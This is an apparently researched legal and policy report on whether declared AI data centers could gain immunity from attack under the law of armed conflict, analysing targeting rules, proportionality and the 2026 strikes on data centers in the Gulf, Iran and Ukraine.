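# Protected status under the law of armed conflict for declared AI compute facilities

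## The proposal and the law it would change

Protected status for AI compute would make certain data centers immune from attack in war. A state would report where its large AI facilities are and let foreign inspectors in. In return, its enemies would owe those sites a protection that ordinary buildings do not have. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for wars between states, already gives similar protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, but not to data centers. Belligerents have attacked data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine since March 2026, as Hall reported in *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026).

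No state appears to have formally proposed such a rule, and no draft text appears to exist. The idea combines designs for verifying limits on AI development, which depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are, with the law of armed conflict, which governs what a belligerent may attack. The two subjects are rarely discussed together.

### What an AI data center is

An AI data center is a building or campus full of servers that train and run AI models. The servers hold specialized chips, such as Nvidia's H100, whose processing power is usually called "compute". A network connects the chips so that thousands can work on one job. Electricity reaches them through a substation and transformers, and nearly all of it turns into heat, which a cooling system must remove. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,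 2025) therefore defines "AI hardware" to include the network, power and cooling equipment as well as the chips.

Operators usually give the size of such a site in megawatts. An Nvidia H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, and the power used by its share of the server, network and cooling roughly doubles that figure. A 300-megawatt site therefore holds about 200,000 chips, and it uses about as much electricity as 250,000 American homes.

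Power use on that scale is hard to conceal because it needs transmission lines and produces heat, which has to leave through banks of fans or cooling towers that a thermal camera can detect from above. Scher and colleagues include power monitoring and thermal imagery among the ways to find chips, and they expect that intelligence agencies already know where the large AI data centers are. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), also describes data centers as difficult to hide, often the size of small cities, and extremely costly to secure against physical attack.

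They are also easy to damage. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough 2025) pointed to their energy footprint and physical vulnerability six months before the first strikes in the Gulf. An attacker can stop the chips by destroying the transformers or the chillers. Fire and the effort to put it out can both damage the inside of the building, as happened at two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in March 2026, according to *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis published by Just Security. UNIDIR observes that companies plan for hackers and natural disasters but do not design these facilities with military threats in mind. This does not mean that one drone can destroy a whole campus, but interrupting a campus's work takes much less than destroying it.

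### What it means to declare one

A state declares a facility by reporting its location and function under an agreement and opening it to checks. States have long done this with weapons plants and nuclear sites. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement with detailed rules for declaring AI facilities. They want to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. They define artificial superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

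The declaration rule covers any cluster with more computing capacity or chip memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or run a job together. The threshold is low enough that three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than almost any individual spends but which a university or medium-sized company could easily afford.

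The declaration threshold follows from the draft's limits on training, the process that sets a model's internal parameters. The draft bans training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so they would need about a hundred weeks, or nearly two years, to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. A developer who stayed below the threshold could therefore break the ban only very slowly, unless they secretly pooled several small clusters.

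Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each party would have to do the following:

- move all such clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can physically reach, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights;
- give the coalition's technical body a register of the chips, with their location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers.

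The party would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. It could not split a cluster to stay below the threshold. If there were too many sites to monitor, the technical body could order the party to merge them.

A state's declaration that a building is an AI compute facility does not establish what the building is used for. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) apply the word "declared" to uses of compute that a state reports itself. Inspectors have to confirm that these uses are what the state claims and rule out unreported uses in both known and hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues are concerned with thousands of chips running for months, a much larger scale than sixteen chips. Even at that scale, they expect that states could circumvent checks built into or attached to the chips until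 research has advanced substantially. Whistleblower programs and staff interviews need less preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

A register of serial numbers cannot show what software a data center is running. This is a serious gap for a protected status, because an enemy asked to spare the data center will want to know that it is not running the other side's targeting software.

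### Transparency in exchange for immunity

A state that follows rules like these makes its compute facilities easier for rivals to target. The register gives rivals the locations and contents, inspectors learn the layout, and consolidation leaves fewer sites to fall back on. Scher and colleagues treat this exposure as useful, since consolidated chips are "easier to surveil and disable if necessary", and their enforcement article relies on that exposure.

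From a military standpoint, dispersing data centers is more prudent than consolidating them. After the strikes in the Gulf, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek 2026) urged governments to prioritize geographic dispersion. Putting the machines underground would also help protect them, but either measure would make inspection harder. An order to consolidate could also affect civilians. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt 2026) warns that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks civilians face in war.

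Each side would disclose where its compute is in return for the other's promise not to attack the declared facilities. If both believe the promise, neither gains much protection by building in tunnels or scattering its sites, so inspectors would still have a manageable number of places to visit.

Protection is meant to compensate owners for the secrecy they lose by declaring a facility, and that loss depends on the site. The location of a 300-megawatt campus is already known, so declaring it reveals little beyond its layout and customers. The owner of a few dozen chips in an ordinary office block loses real concealment, but an enemy seems unlikely to agree to spare every office block that holds half a million dollars' worth of servers. A workable rule might therefore have to require states to declare both large and small facilities but protect only the large ones, which would leave the owners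 of small facilities exposed and unprotected.

Fear of attack is only one reason to hide compute. A state may also want to protect its models from spies or break limits it has agreed to, and immunity addresses neither motive. It also does not help a government that expects its enemy to ignore it once compute begins to decide battles. Such a government would probably declare some of its chips and hide the rest. At most, immunity weakens the case for concealment, and how much depends on whether states trust it.

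### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how belligerents may fight. A separate body of law governs whether a state may resort to force at all. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense. Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes treats the two bodies of law as strictly separate. Whether Iran broke the Charter had no bearing on whether the data centers were lawful targets, because the law of armed conflict binds aggressor and victim alike.

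Because of this separation, a protected data center would stay protected even if its owner had started the war, which the victim of an invasion may find hard to accept. A state that attacked a listed site could not excuse the attack by showing that it was acting in self-defense. The rules would also apply from the start of hostilities. An international armed conflict begins when one state engages in hostilities with another, even without a declaration of war, so a single surprise raid on a rival's data center would be covered.

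The rules come mainly from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and customary law, which arises from general practice that states accept as law and binds even states that have signed no treaty. Additional Protocol I is a treaty that 175 states had ratified by June 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but some of the most important military powers had not ratified it. The table combines that article with the United Nations list of parties as of 14 June 2024.

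| State | Position under Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|
| China | Party since 1983 |
| United Arab Emirates | Party since 1983 |
| Bahrain | Party since 1986 |
| Russia | Party since 1989 |
| Ukraine | Party since 1990 |
| United States | Signed in 1977, never ratified |
| Iran | Signed in 1977, never ratified |
| Pakistan | Signed in 1977, never ratified |
| Israel | Never signed |
| India | Never signed |

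The United Nations lists the United States and Israel only as parties to Additional Protocol III, a separate 2005 treaty about a protective emblem. China, Russia and the UAE attached reservations or declarations when they joined Protocol I.

Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, so all of it applies between them. Between Iran and its two Gulf neighbors, only one side is a party, so Just Security judges the strikes on Amazon facilities by customary law. The same is true of the United States and China, where only China is a party. This pairing matters most because any agreement on AI would depend on those two countries. A new article in the Protocol would not bind the United States unless it ratified the treaty or accepted the article in some other form.

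For ordinary targeting, the gap is smaller than the table suggests. Customary law already prohibits attacks on civilian objects and attacks that would do excessive civilian harm, and it requires feasible precautions. The Protocol's definition of a military objective is universally accepted, according to Just Security, which cites the US Department of Defense's own manual. But a new immunity would be hard to establish through custom, which requires general practice. States have no practice of sparing data centers because someone has declared them, and what practice there has been since March 2026 consists of attacks on data centers.

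### Three levels of protection

Every data center starts with ordinary civilian protection. An enemy may not attack it unless it becomes a military objective, which means roughly that it contributes to military action and that hitting it would bring a definite advantage. The law has no category between the two. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026) therefore calls the concept of a "dual-use object" misleading, since anything that meets the test is a military objective, whatever else it does. A data center that serves both a bank and an army can thus lose its civilian status, though an attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians.

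**Special protection** can survive that change. A military hospital belongs to the armed forces, but an enemy must still respect it. The Protocol's rule on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations follows the same principle, with exceptions. Objects have this protection because of the kind of object they are, so a dam does not have to be put on a list first.

A **negotiated immunity** covers particular places that states have named to one another. It binds only the states that agree to it, but they can attach any conditions, such as regular inspection or a ban on military workloads, and can agree that the immunity will lapse if the owner breaks a condition.

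Protected status for declared compute would borrow from both special protection and negotiated immunity. It would take from the dam rule the principle that an object can be militarily useful and still off limits, and it would list the protected sites in a register like the one in the draft agreement. The legal form would determine which states are bound. The United States and China could exchange lists without consulting anyone else, but their deal would not bind Iran or Russia. A general treaty could cover more states, but only those that ratified it, and the ratification record in the table is not encouraging.

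The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues does not require data centers to be located away from cities, but they note that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. That would weaken even the ordinary civilian protection data centers have now.

No treaty names data centers. Stratheia's *The Algorithm Has No Geneva Convention*, a commentary on the war with Iran, argues that the law was built on the assumption that civilian and military infrastructure can be separated, and that this assumption no longer holds at all. Even so, the ordinary rules on targets, precautions and civilian harm apply to a data center as they do to a bridge or a power station. The law has no rule that keeps a data center off limits once it has become a military objective.

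## When a data center may lawfully be attacked

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a data center is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

An attacker must establish both conditions for each object separately. As Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains, an attacker may not classify a country's whole energy sector as a military objective and then strike any part of it. The same reasoning rules out treating an enemy's "cloud" as one target. Even when a data center meets both conditions, the attacker must comply with the rules on proportionality and precautions.

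### Nature, location, use and purpose

Some objects, such as warplanes and air defense systems, contribute to military action by their nature and remain military objectives even when idle. Just Security's guide concludes that civilian infrastructure can never qualify by nature. The Lieber Institute makes an exception for data centers that are integral to military infrastructure. Location matters mainly for data centers on military bases or in secure military areas where the chips are close to the forces that need them.

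Most cases depend on the object's use, meaning what the enemy does with it now, or its purpose, meaning what the enemy intends to do with it later. An attacker does not have to wait for military use to begin, but lawyers disagree about how much evidence of intention is enough. Under Just Security's guide, the evidence must be reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the military use will happen, and the mere possibility of converting the object is not enough. *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (Articles of War, 2026) points out that the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual has looser wording, "intended or possible use in the future". Almost any AI data center has a possible military use, because chips that run a chatbot can also run a model that analyzes drone footage.

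The Lieber Institute also reads "purpose" broadly. It suggests that a contract for military use of the equipment can be enough to show intention, and that computers with exceptionally high processing power could qualify because an army might use them for battlefield simulations. Its example is the supercomputer El Capitan, which is already used in the American program for simulating nuclear weapons. That makes it weak support for targeting commercial chips because of their capability alone.

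Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes is stricter about contracts, treating a commercial relationship between Amazon and a military as irrelevant unless the particular data center serves that military or will do so. The two positions may be compatible, since an attacker can learn a good deal about a given building in Dubai from a lease on named servers, but nothing from a general cloud contract.

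The dispute matters for declared compute because a declaration discloses what a facility can do. An enemy that treats capability as proof of purpose could cite the register as grounds for an attack.

### Storage, training and running models

The threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low. The contribution must be real, but it need not be direct, and the amount of civilian use is irrelevant. A power plant that supplies a command post qualifies even if nearly all its output goes to households. Just Security's Gulf analysis treats data centers as meeting the threshold if they store or process military intelligence, support operational planning or power military AI. It excludes a center that holds only personnel records for civilian employees with no military role, such as park rangers working for the US Army Corps of Engineers.

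The type of computing affects what an attacker gains from a strike:

- **Storage.** The strike destroys military data or cuts off access to it, and the gain depends partly on whether copies exist elsewhere.
- **Running a model.** The strike interrupts whatever the model was doing for the enemy, such as identifying targets. Urgent military tasks favor nearby computers because data takes time to travel. For this reason, Just Security thinks that any military use of the Gulf sites more likely involved running AI than storing data.
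- **Training.** The strike stops a military model from being finished or updated. This applies only if the training is under way or planned.

A data center does not qualify as a military objective solely because it trained a military model that the army later deployed. The army can copy the model's parameters to other machines, and bombing the data center does nothing to those copies. The data center does qualify if the army still sends it new battlefield data to update the model, or if there is good evidence that the army will.

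A hall's status can therefore change with the work it is running. A three-month training run for a defense ministry could make the hall a military objective while the run lasts. Afterward the hall becomes civilian again, unless there is a reasonable basis for expecting more military work. An enemy watching from above may be unable to tell military from civilian work, because chips give off much the same heat for any customer.

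### Military advantage and backups

The advantage must be military, concrete and perceptible, though it need not be immediate. Just Security's guide excludes political, economic and psychological gains, including pushing an enemy into negotiations. It criticizes the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on claims from the war between those countries, for describing effective pressure to end a war as a military advantage.

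Cloud companies keep copies of data at several sites and can move workloads between them, so a strike on one site may achieve little. Lawyers disagree about what follows:

- UNIDIR holds that an attacker must assess the advantage independently of any backups.
- Just Security's Gulf analysis holds that hitting one of several sites still offers a definite advantage, but a limited one. The small gain then counts against the attack when the attacker weighs it against civilian harm.
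- The Lieber Institute holds that copies elsewhere may mean there is no definite advantage at all, in which case the site stays civilian. It applies the same reasoning to specialized computers if the enemy has several alternatives.

The first two positions differ less than they appear to. UNIDIR is discussing whether a data center qualifies as a military objective, and Just Security also does not treat backups as decisive on that question. The Lieber Institute's reading would protect more sites, but an army with three copies of a vital database could argue that each site is immune because of the other two. Considering backups under proportionality avoids this problem and still gives them some weight.

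Backups also help less with AI compute than with stored data. Copying a file is easy, but an army that loses several thousand chips needs as many free chips somewhere else. An attacker will seldom know whether the operator has that much spare capacity.

### When the attacker is unsure

The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat an object as civilian if there is doubt about whether it is a military objective. From 2015, the US Defense Department's law of war manual rejected any legal duty to presume civilian status, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. Its July 2023 update introduced such a presumption, according to *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (Voss, 2023).

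A presumption does not settle how much certainty is enough to overcome it. Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns* objects that some doubt almost always exists in targeting, so a lawyer who cannot name the required degree of certainty can give a commander little guidance. In Just Security's Gulf analysis, the answer depends on the value of the target, the chance of success, the degree of uncertainty and the civilian harm if the attacker is wrong. An attacker may not bomb a data center to find out what it does, which is roughly the reason Iranian state media gave for the Gulf strikes.

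Whether a data center is used for military purposes is often in doubt because operators rarely disclose which customers' work runs where. Inspection could reduce that doubt. A credible finding that a hall runs no military workloads would make an attack much harder to justify, but inspectors might instead find such workloads and give the enemy the evidence it lacked.

A special status could add protection even for a purely civilian site. Article 52 already makes such a site immune from attack, but that immunity depends on what the enemy believes about its tenants and their plans.

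### One tenant and the whole building

Under the majority approach, an entire building becomes a military objective once any part of it contributes to military action, provided that attacking it offers a definite advantage. In the words of the American manual, "objects that contain military objectives are military objectives". An army that keeps equipment in one corner of a warehouse therefore makes the whole warehouse a target. This status does not extend to separate structures, so if an army fills only some of the tanks in a fuel depot, an enemy may attack only those tanks.

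*Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021) adds that a tunnel or covered walkway does not normally turn two buildings into one. A military tenant's legal effect is therefore more limited in a data center with four separate halls than in one with a single enormous hall.

The same article proposes an alternative. If an attacker can identify and strike only the part of a building that the enemy is using, only that part is a military objective and the rest stays civilian. Otherwise, the whole building is a military objective. The article acknowledges that no state was known to hold this view. This approach would also demand more of armies with precise weapons and good intelligence than of others, although the law already does so elsewhere.

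The Lieber Institute would assess three parts of a data center separately: the building and its support systems, the servers and network equipment, and the data and applications. Just Security's Gulf analysis treats the building and its servers as one objective because the servers are probably fixed to the building and networked together. A missile is unlikely to destroy one rack and spare the next, but the choice of approach still affects which losses the attacker has to weigh.

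Moffet and Travers (2026) take a stricter position in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They argue that a physical attack on a mixed data center may be indiscriminate, and so unlawful, because no bomb can hit only the military servers. They rely partly on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations. Their argument is difficult to reconcile with the majority approach, which treats the building itself as a specific target. It has more force when military work moves between several sites and the attacker does not know which one is hosting it.

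### What counts as civilian harm

Under the proportionality rule, an attacker must weigh the deaths, injuries and property damage that civilians are likely to suffer against the concrete and direct military advantage expected from the attack, and may not go ahead if the harm would be excessive. The main disagreement is over the civilian parts of a building that has become a military objective.

The United States and Israel do not count damage to the civilian parts of a military objective in the proportionality calculation. *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*, by Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, gives the example of a building with thirty apartments, one of which holds weapons. The calculation leaves out the loss of the other twenty-nine homes but includes the lives of the people inside. Denmark's 2020 manual takes a similar legal position on indivisible objects, but as a matter of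 policy Danish forces count the civilian share when it has particular and direct importance for protected people.

Israel does count civilian belongings inside the building, such as furniture. It is unclear whether a bank's leased servers should be treated like the furniture or like the walls. If they are fixed to the building, as Just Security assumes, they are closer to the walls.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) agrees that the whole building is a military objective but would still count damage to its civilian parts and the loss of its civilian functions. Otherwise, a minor military use could remove everything else in the building from the calculation. The 2021 Articles of War article counters that the treaty counts damage only to civilian objects, which by definition exclude military objectives. It adds that the ICRC's approach rewards armies for moving into large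 civilian buildings.

The textual objection is hard to answer, but accepting it has greater consequences for larger buildings, and data halls are very large.

Under both views, deaths and injuries among staff, damage to neighboring buildings and foreseeable physical harm further away all count. The last category includes patient deaths that are likely to result if a strike disables medical systems. Mere inconvenience does not count, so losing access to a bank account would matter only if it led to something like severe hunger.

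It is also unsettled whether losing a system's function can ever count without physical harm, and whether data is itself an "object" that an attack can damage. The law is therefore least clear about the most widespread effect of bombing a data center, the loss of services. Hathaway and colleagues want states to settle the point by counting civilians' loss of use.

An attacker has a separate duty to take precautions, which includes verifying the target and looking for a less harmful way to get the same military result. In the ICRC's view, this could mean disabling particular servers with a cyber operation, or hitting only one section of a hall, if either is feasible. In the American and Israeli view, the attacker need not take such care to spare civilian servers within the objective, but must still try to spare the staff and the neighbors, for instance by attacking when few people are at work.

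Commanders who disregard civilian functions also take a legal risk. International tribunals have inferred that civilians were the real target of attacks that appeared disproportionate. The International Criminal Court has issued warrants against senior Russian officials over strikes on Ukraine's electricity network, alleging both attacks on civilian objects and excessive harm.

### Data centers that only help pay for a war

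The United States also accepts attacks on objects that contribute to an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability. The usual example is oil for export, because the revenue pays for weapons. Defenders of this view cite the Union's destruction of Confederate cotton in the American Civil War. More recently, the United States bombed oil facilities and cash stores held by the Islamic State (ISIS), and French, Russian and British leaders justified attacks on the group's oil by pointing to the revenue it earned.

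Most states and experts reject the doctrine because the connection between income and fighting is too remote. Several NATO countries opposed an American push to target Afghan poppy production, whose profits funded the insurgency. Expert groups that drafted manuals on naval, air and cyber warfare also rejected the doctrine. Their main concern is that almost any taxable business helps sustain a war. Supporters reply that the requirement of a definite military advantage still rules out attacks on most such businesses.

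The dispute determines whether an enemy may attack a data center that has no military customers. A campus that sells computing abroad brings in foreign currency, much as an oil terminal does. The majority view treats that income as irrelevant, but on the American view it could make the campus a target if it mattered enough to the war. The American view is uncomfortable for the United States itself, which has about 45 percent of the world's more than 12,000 data centers, according to Moffet and Travers.

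### How the United States has applied the doctrine

Hathaway and colleagues studied American practice in the war against ISIS in Iraq and Syria. They collected the US-led coalition's public strike summaries from October 2014 to the end of 2018, which contained 9,611 entries and 32,376 targets. They used automated text analysis and hand coding to sort the targets into one military category and fourteen dual-use categories, including water, electricity, housing, transport, and media and telecommunications.

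Military personnel, equipment and facilities were the most frequent targets, but the summaries also listed large numbers of dual-use objects. In and around Mosul, the most common dual-use categories were vehicles, transport infrastructure and residential buildings. The coalition destroyed all five of the city's major bridges to make it harder for ISIS to resupply.

Reporting on the ground showed that coalition strikes had hit schools, medical facilities and religious sites. The summaries never listed any of these as targets, partly because they usually described a target by its alleged military use. In December 2015 the coalition released a video of a strike on what it called a car-bomb factory. The site was the main water-treatment plant in the Iraqi town of Qayyarah. ISIS had stored explosives there, but the plant was still treating water.

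Hathaway and colleagues accepted the official descriptions as given when they built the dataset, so it undercounts dual-use targets. It also covers a war against an armed group that governed cities, and it has no category for data centers. The dataset is still relevant because of how targets were classified. A military that describes a water plant by the explosives inside it could as easily describe a data center as a "command node" and leave out the hospitals that depend on it.

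### What the defender must do

The defending state also has duties. Article 58 of the Protocol requires it, to the maximum extent feasible, to move civilians and civilian objects away from military objectives, avoid putting military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take other necessary precautions. Customary law contains a similar duty. McKenzie and Massingham apply Article 58 to digital infrastructure and argue that its designers must take the obligation into account.

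Just Security's Gulf analysis describes three ways to comply. A state can keep military work out of data centers that serve civilians. South Korea has a separate Defense Integrated Data Center, and when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian data and services were unaffected. A state that needs a commercial provider can put its military work in physically separate units, such as the self-contained modular data centers that Amazon supplies to the US Department of Defense. If neither is possible, the state can at least avoid sharing a center with critical services such as health and banking.

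It is unclear how far the law requires states to separate military from civilian computing. Moffet and Travers argue that states must put the two in physically separate data centers, just as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty to take feasible precautions requires this. Whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on how it affects military success, and Israel maintains that large technology companies offer capabilities its own data centers cannot match. An army can use that argument to justify extensive sharing of data centers with civilians. Even if a defender fails to separate its workloads, the attacker must still observe proportionality and take precautions.

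### An invented campus

Suppose a company runs a data center campus with four separate 50-megawatt halls. A defense ministry rents 10 megawatts in the third hall, enough for roughly 6,700 H100 chips, and uses the chips to identify targets in an ongoing war. The other 40 megawatts in that hall serve banks, a university and a hospital group. The other three halls have only civilian customers.

On the majority approach, the whole third hall is a military objective because the ministry's chips there are helping the enemy fight, and destroying them would disrupt that work. The other three halls remain civilian. The ministry occupies 20 percent of the third hall and 5 percent of the campus, but neither percentage determines the hall's status. If all four halls were under one roof, the entire 200-megawatt facility could be a lawful target.

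An attacker who knows only that the ministry is somewhere on the campus may not bomb every hall to be sure of hitting the right one. If the attacker has identified the third hall, the attacker next weighs the expected harm. The table compares the American and Israeli view, the ICRC's view and the alternative proposed in the 2021 Articles of War article.

| Expected harm | United States and Israel | ICRC | Articles of War alternative |
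|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's 10 MW | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Other 40 MW in the third hall | Not counted | Counted | Counted only if the attacker can strike the ministry's section alone |
| Damage to the other three halls | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Deaths and injuries among staff | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Foreseeable patient deaths after hospital systems fail | Counted | Counted | Counted |
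| Lost services without physical harm | Unsettled, but inconvenience is excluded | Loss of the hall's civilian functions counted | Loss of use alone not counted |

The 40 megawatts in the second row correspond to about 27,000 chips, worth more than $800 million at the 2025 price of $500,000 for sixteen chips. One view gives the loss of that hardware no weight, and another gives it full weight. Even so, the ICRC's approach would not necessarily prohibit the strike. If the ministry's model is selecting targets every day and cannot quickly move elsewhere, the military advantage is considerable, and there is no formula for comparing it with the dollar value of damaged servers. The likely effect on hospital patients could matter more than the hardware.

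Suppose that one substation feeds all four halls. It powers the ministry's chips, so it can be a military objective in its own right. Destroying it might directly damage only a few transformers, but it would stop the whole campus, including 190 megawatts of civilian computing, once the backup generators ran out of fuel. Unless the outage foreseeably killed or injured people or damaged civilian property, an attacker who counted only physical harm would have little to weigh against the strike. Shutting down four halls could then be easier to justify than burning down one. Under the ICRC's approach, the attacker would also have to count the loss of the substation's civilian function.

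The ministry could avoid most of this by moving its chips to a fifth building, away from the others and with its own power supply. The chips would cost about $200 million at the same price. A large defense ministry could probably afford that, but getting them quickly during a war might be difficult. The third hall would then become civilian again, provided the ministry had no plans to return. The new building would be easier to attack lawfully, because an attacker would have fewer civilian losses to weigh.

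## The attacks on data centers in 2026

Belligerents in two wars attacked data centers in 2026. Iran hit Amazon sites in the Gulf in March and April, while American or Israeli forces apparently hit data centers in Tehran. Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers in mid-September. Ukraine responded in October by striking Yandex, which runs Russia's largest search engine, and sites serving two other Russian companies. The legality of each strike depends largely on whether a military was using the particular building, and no attacker appears to have published evidence of such use.

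### The Gulf strikes

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states. On March 1, Shahed 136 drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward, apparently by a drone that hit nearby. According to Just Security's Gulf analysis, it was unclear whether that drone had missed the data center or had a different target. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* describes the Gulf attacks as the first time a country deliberately targeted commercial data centers in wartime, although Ukrainian hackers had destroyed data in a data center linked to the Russian military in 2024.

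AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", which are groups of data centers meant to fail independently. According to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026), the March strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Keeping a copy in a second zone therefore did not always help. Three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing service Careem reported outages.

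On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it had permanently lost all customer data in one UAE zone and in every Bahrain zone. It was still trying to recover data in the other two UAE zones, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*.

Later attacks may have caused some of Bahrain's losses. The Financial Times reported another drone strike on an AWS site there on April 1, and the digital rights group SMEX describes further damage in March and April. Two other Iranian claims have less support. Iranian state media announced an attack on an Oracle data center in Dubai on April 2. Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities, but Microsoft denied any hit or outage.

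### Iran's explanation

Iranian state television linked the AWS sites to the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". According to Abuwasel, state media also argued that American forces relied on Amazon's cloud to run models such as Anthropic's Claude, and that these models helped them analyze intelligence and simulate battles.

Part of this is well founded. Amazon is one of four companies that hold the Pentagon's main cloud contract, and American forces reportedly used Claude in the war against Iran. But neither fact shows that the buildings Iran hit were doing military work. American rules require cloud contractors to store government data inside the United States, unless it is on Defense Department premises or an official has authorized an exception. The Gulf sites were not on American bases. According to The Intercept, Microsoft's cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon are in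 Iowa and Virginia, and Oracle's Pentagon facilities are in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon does not disclose the locations of its Pentagon facilities.

Military use of the data centers is still possible. Work for the armed forces of the UAE or Bahrain would also count, because Iran was fighting those two states as well. Just Security found no public information on whether any military was using the sites. It concluded that the strikes violated the ban on attacking civilian objects unless a military was using the sites or was almost certain to use them in the future.

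Even Amazon might not have been able to tell whether its data centers hosted military workloads. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often "technically opaque, even to providers themselves". Google executives had worried internally that they could not tell how the Israeli military was using their services. An operator could therefore declare in good faith that a site hosts no military workloads and be wrong.

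Iran's threats later widened from particular buildings to whole companies. On March 11 the semi-official Tasnim News Agency listed dozens of facilities in the region, including Microsoft and Google data centers, as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure". On March 31 state media announced that Iran would target American companies, including Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Intel, HP and Dell. The law of armed conflict requires each object to be assessed separately, so a company's nationality or its contracts elsewhere cannot make all its property a lawful target.

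The Georgia Tech article suggests other motives. Iran may have wanted to punish the UAE for its ties with Washington or to unsettle the world economy. Or it may have hit the data centers because they were large, fragile and without their own air defenses. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and by the article's count only four struck data centers. That looks more like opportunism than a systematic campaign against military computing.

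### The strikes in Tehran

A missile struck a Tehran data center run by Bank Sepah, a state-owned Iranian bank, on March 11. American or Israeli forces apparently fired it, according to a Jerusalem Post report that the Georgia Tech article cites. SMEX cites civil society reports that the two countries' forces struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard.

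If the Guard was using that site for operations or intelligence, it was probably a military objective. Striking a bank's data center needs a more specific explanation, because state ownership does not make a building a military objective. Neither account includes an American or Israeli justification, so these strikes are weak evidence of how the two governments interpret the law. They do suggest that both sides attacked data centers.

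### Russia's campaign in Ukraine

Russia has struck many more sites than Iran did. On September 25, Russian forces hit a Kyiv office building that housed a data center of the telecom company Datagroup, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. The next day they hit a data center of another provider, Cosmonova, which had to shut down. Several television channels went off the air, and the strikes left some Kyiv residents without internet, as Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026) reported.

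On October 19 a ballistic missile destroyed a Datagroup data center. Datagroup reported no employee injuries and again used backup sites. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026) listed ten facilities or sets of equipment that had been damaged in Kyiv by then. The list included the hosting companies CityHost.UA and MiroHost, a partner of the television platform Megogo, and an internet exchange whose failure cut off subscribers in Kyiv, Vinnytsia and Khmelnytskyi.

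Russian claims do not always match that list. On October 6 the Russian Defense Ministry announced strikes on four data centers, Parkovyi, Ukrtelecom, Giga and Podolskyi, according to Xinhua's *Russia raids Ukrainian data centers* (2026). None appears on the Ukrainian list under those names. This does not disprove the claim, because hosting companies often rent space in data centers that other companies own. The ministry also claimed to have hit a data center of Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, but the Ukrainian list mentions damage to Kyivstar's head office.

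The campaign continued into December. On December 2, the ministry reported strikes on a data center in Dnipro and logistics sites in Odesa and Pryluky, according to Infox.ru's *Россия ударила по ЦОДу и логистическим центрам на Украине* (2026).

Few reports describe deaths or injuries at the data centers themselves. A fire on September 28 at Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences killed one person and injured three, according to Kyiv's mayor. A Ukrtelecom office is nearby, but the intended target is unclear.

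### Intelligence, troop control and a "digital detox"

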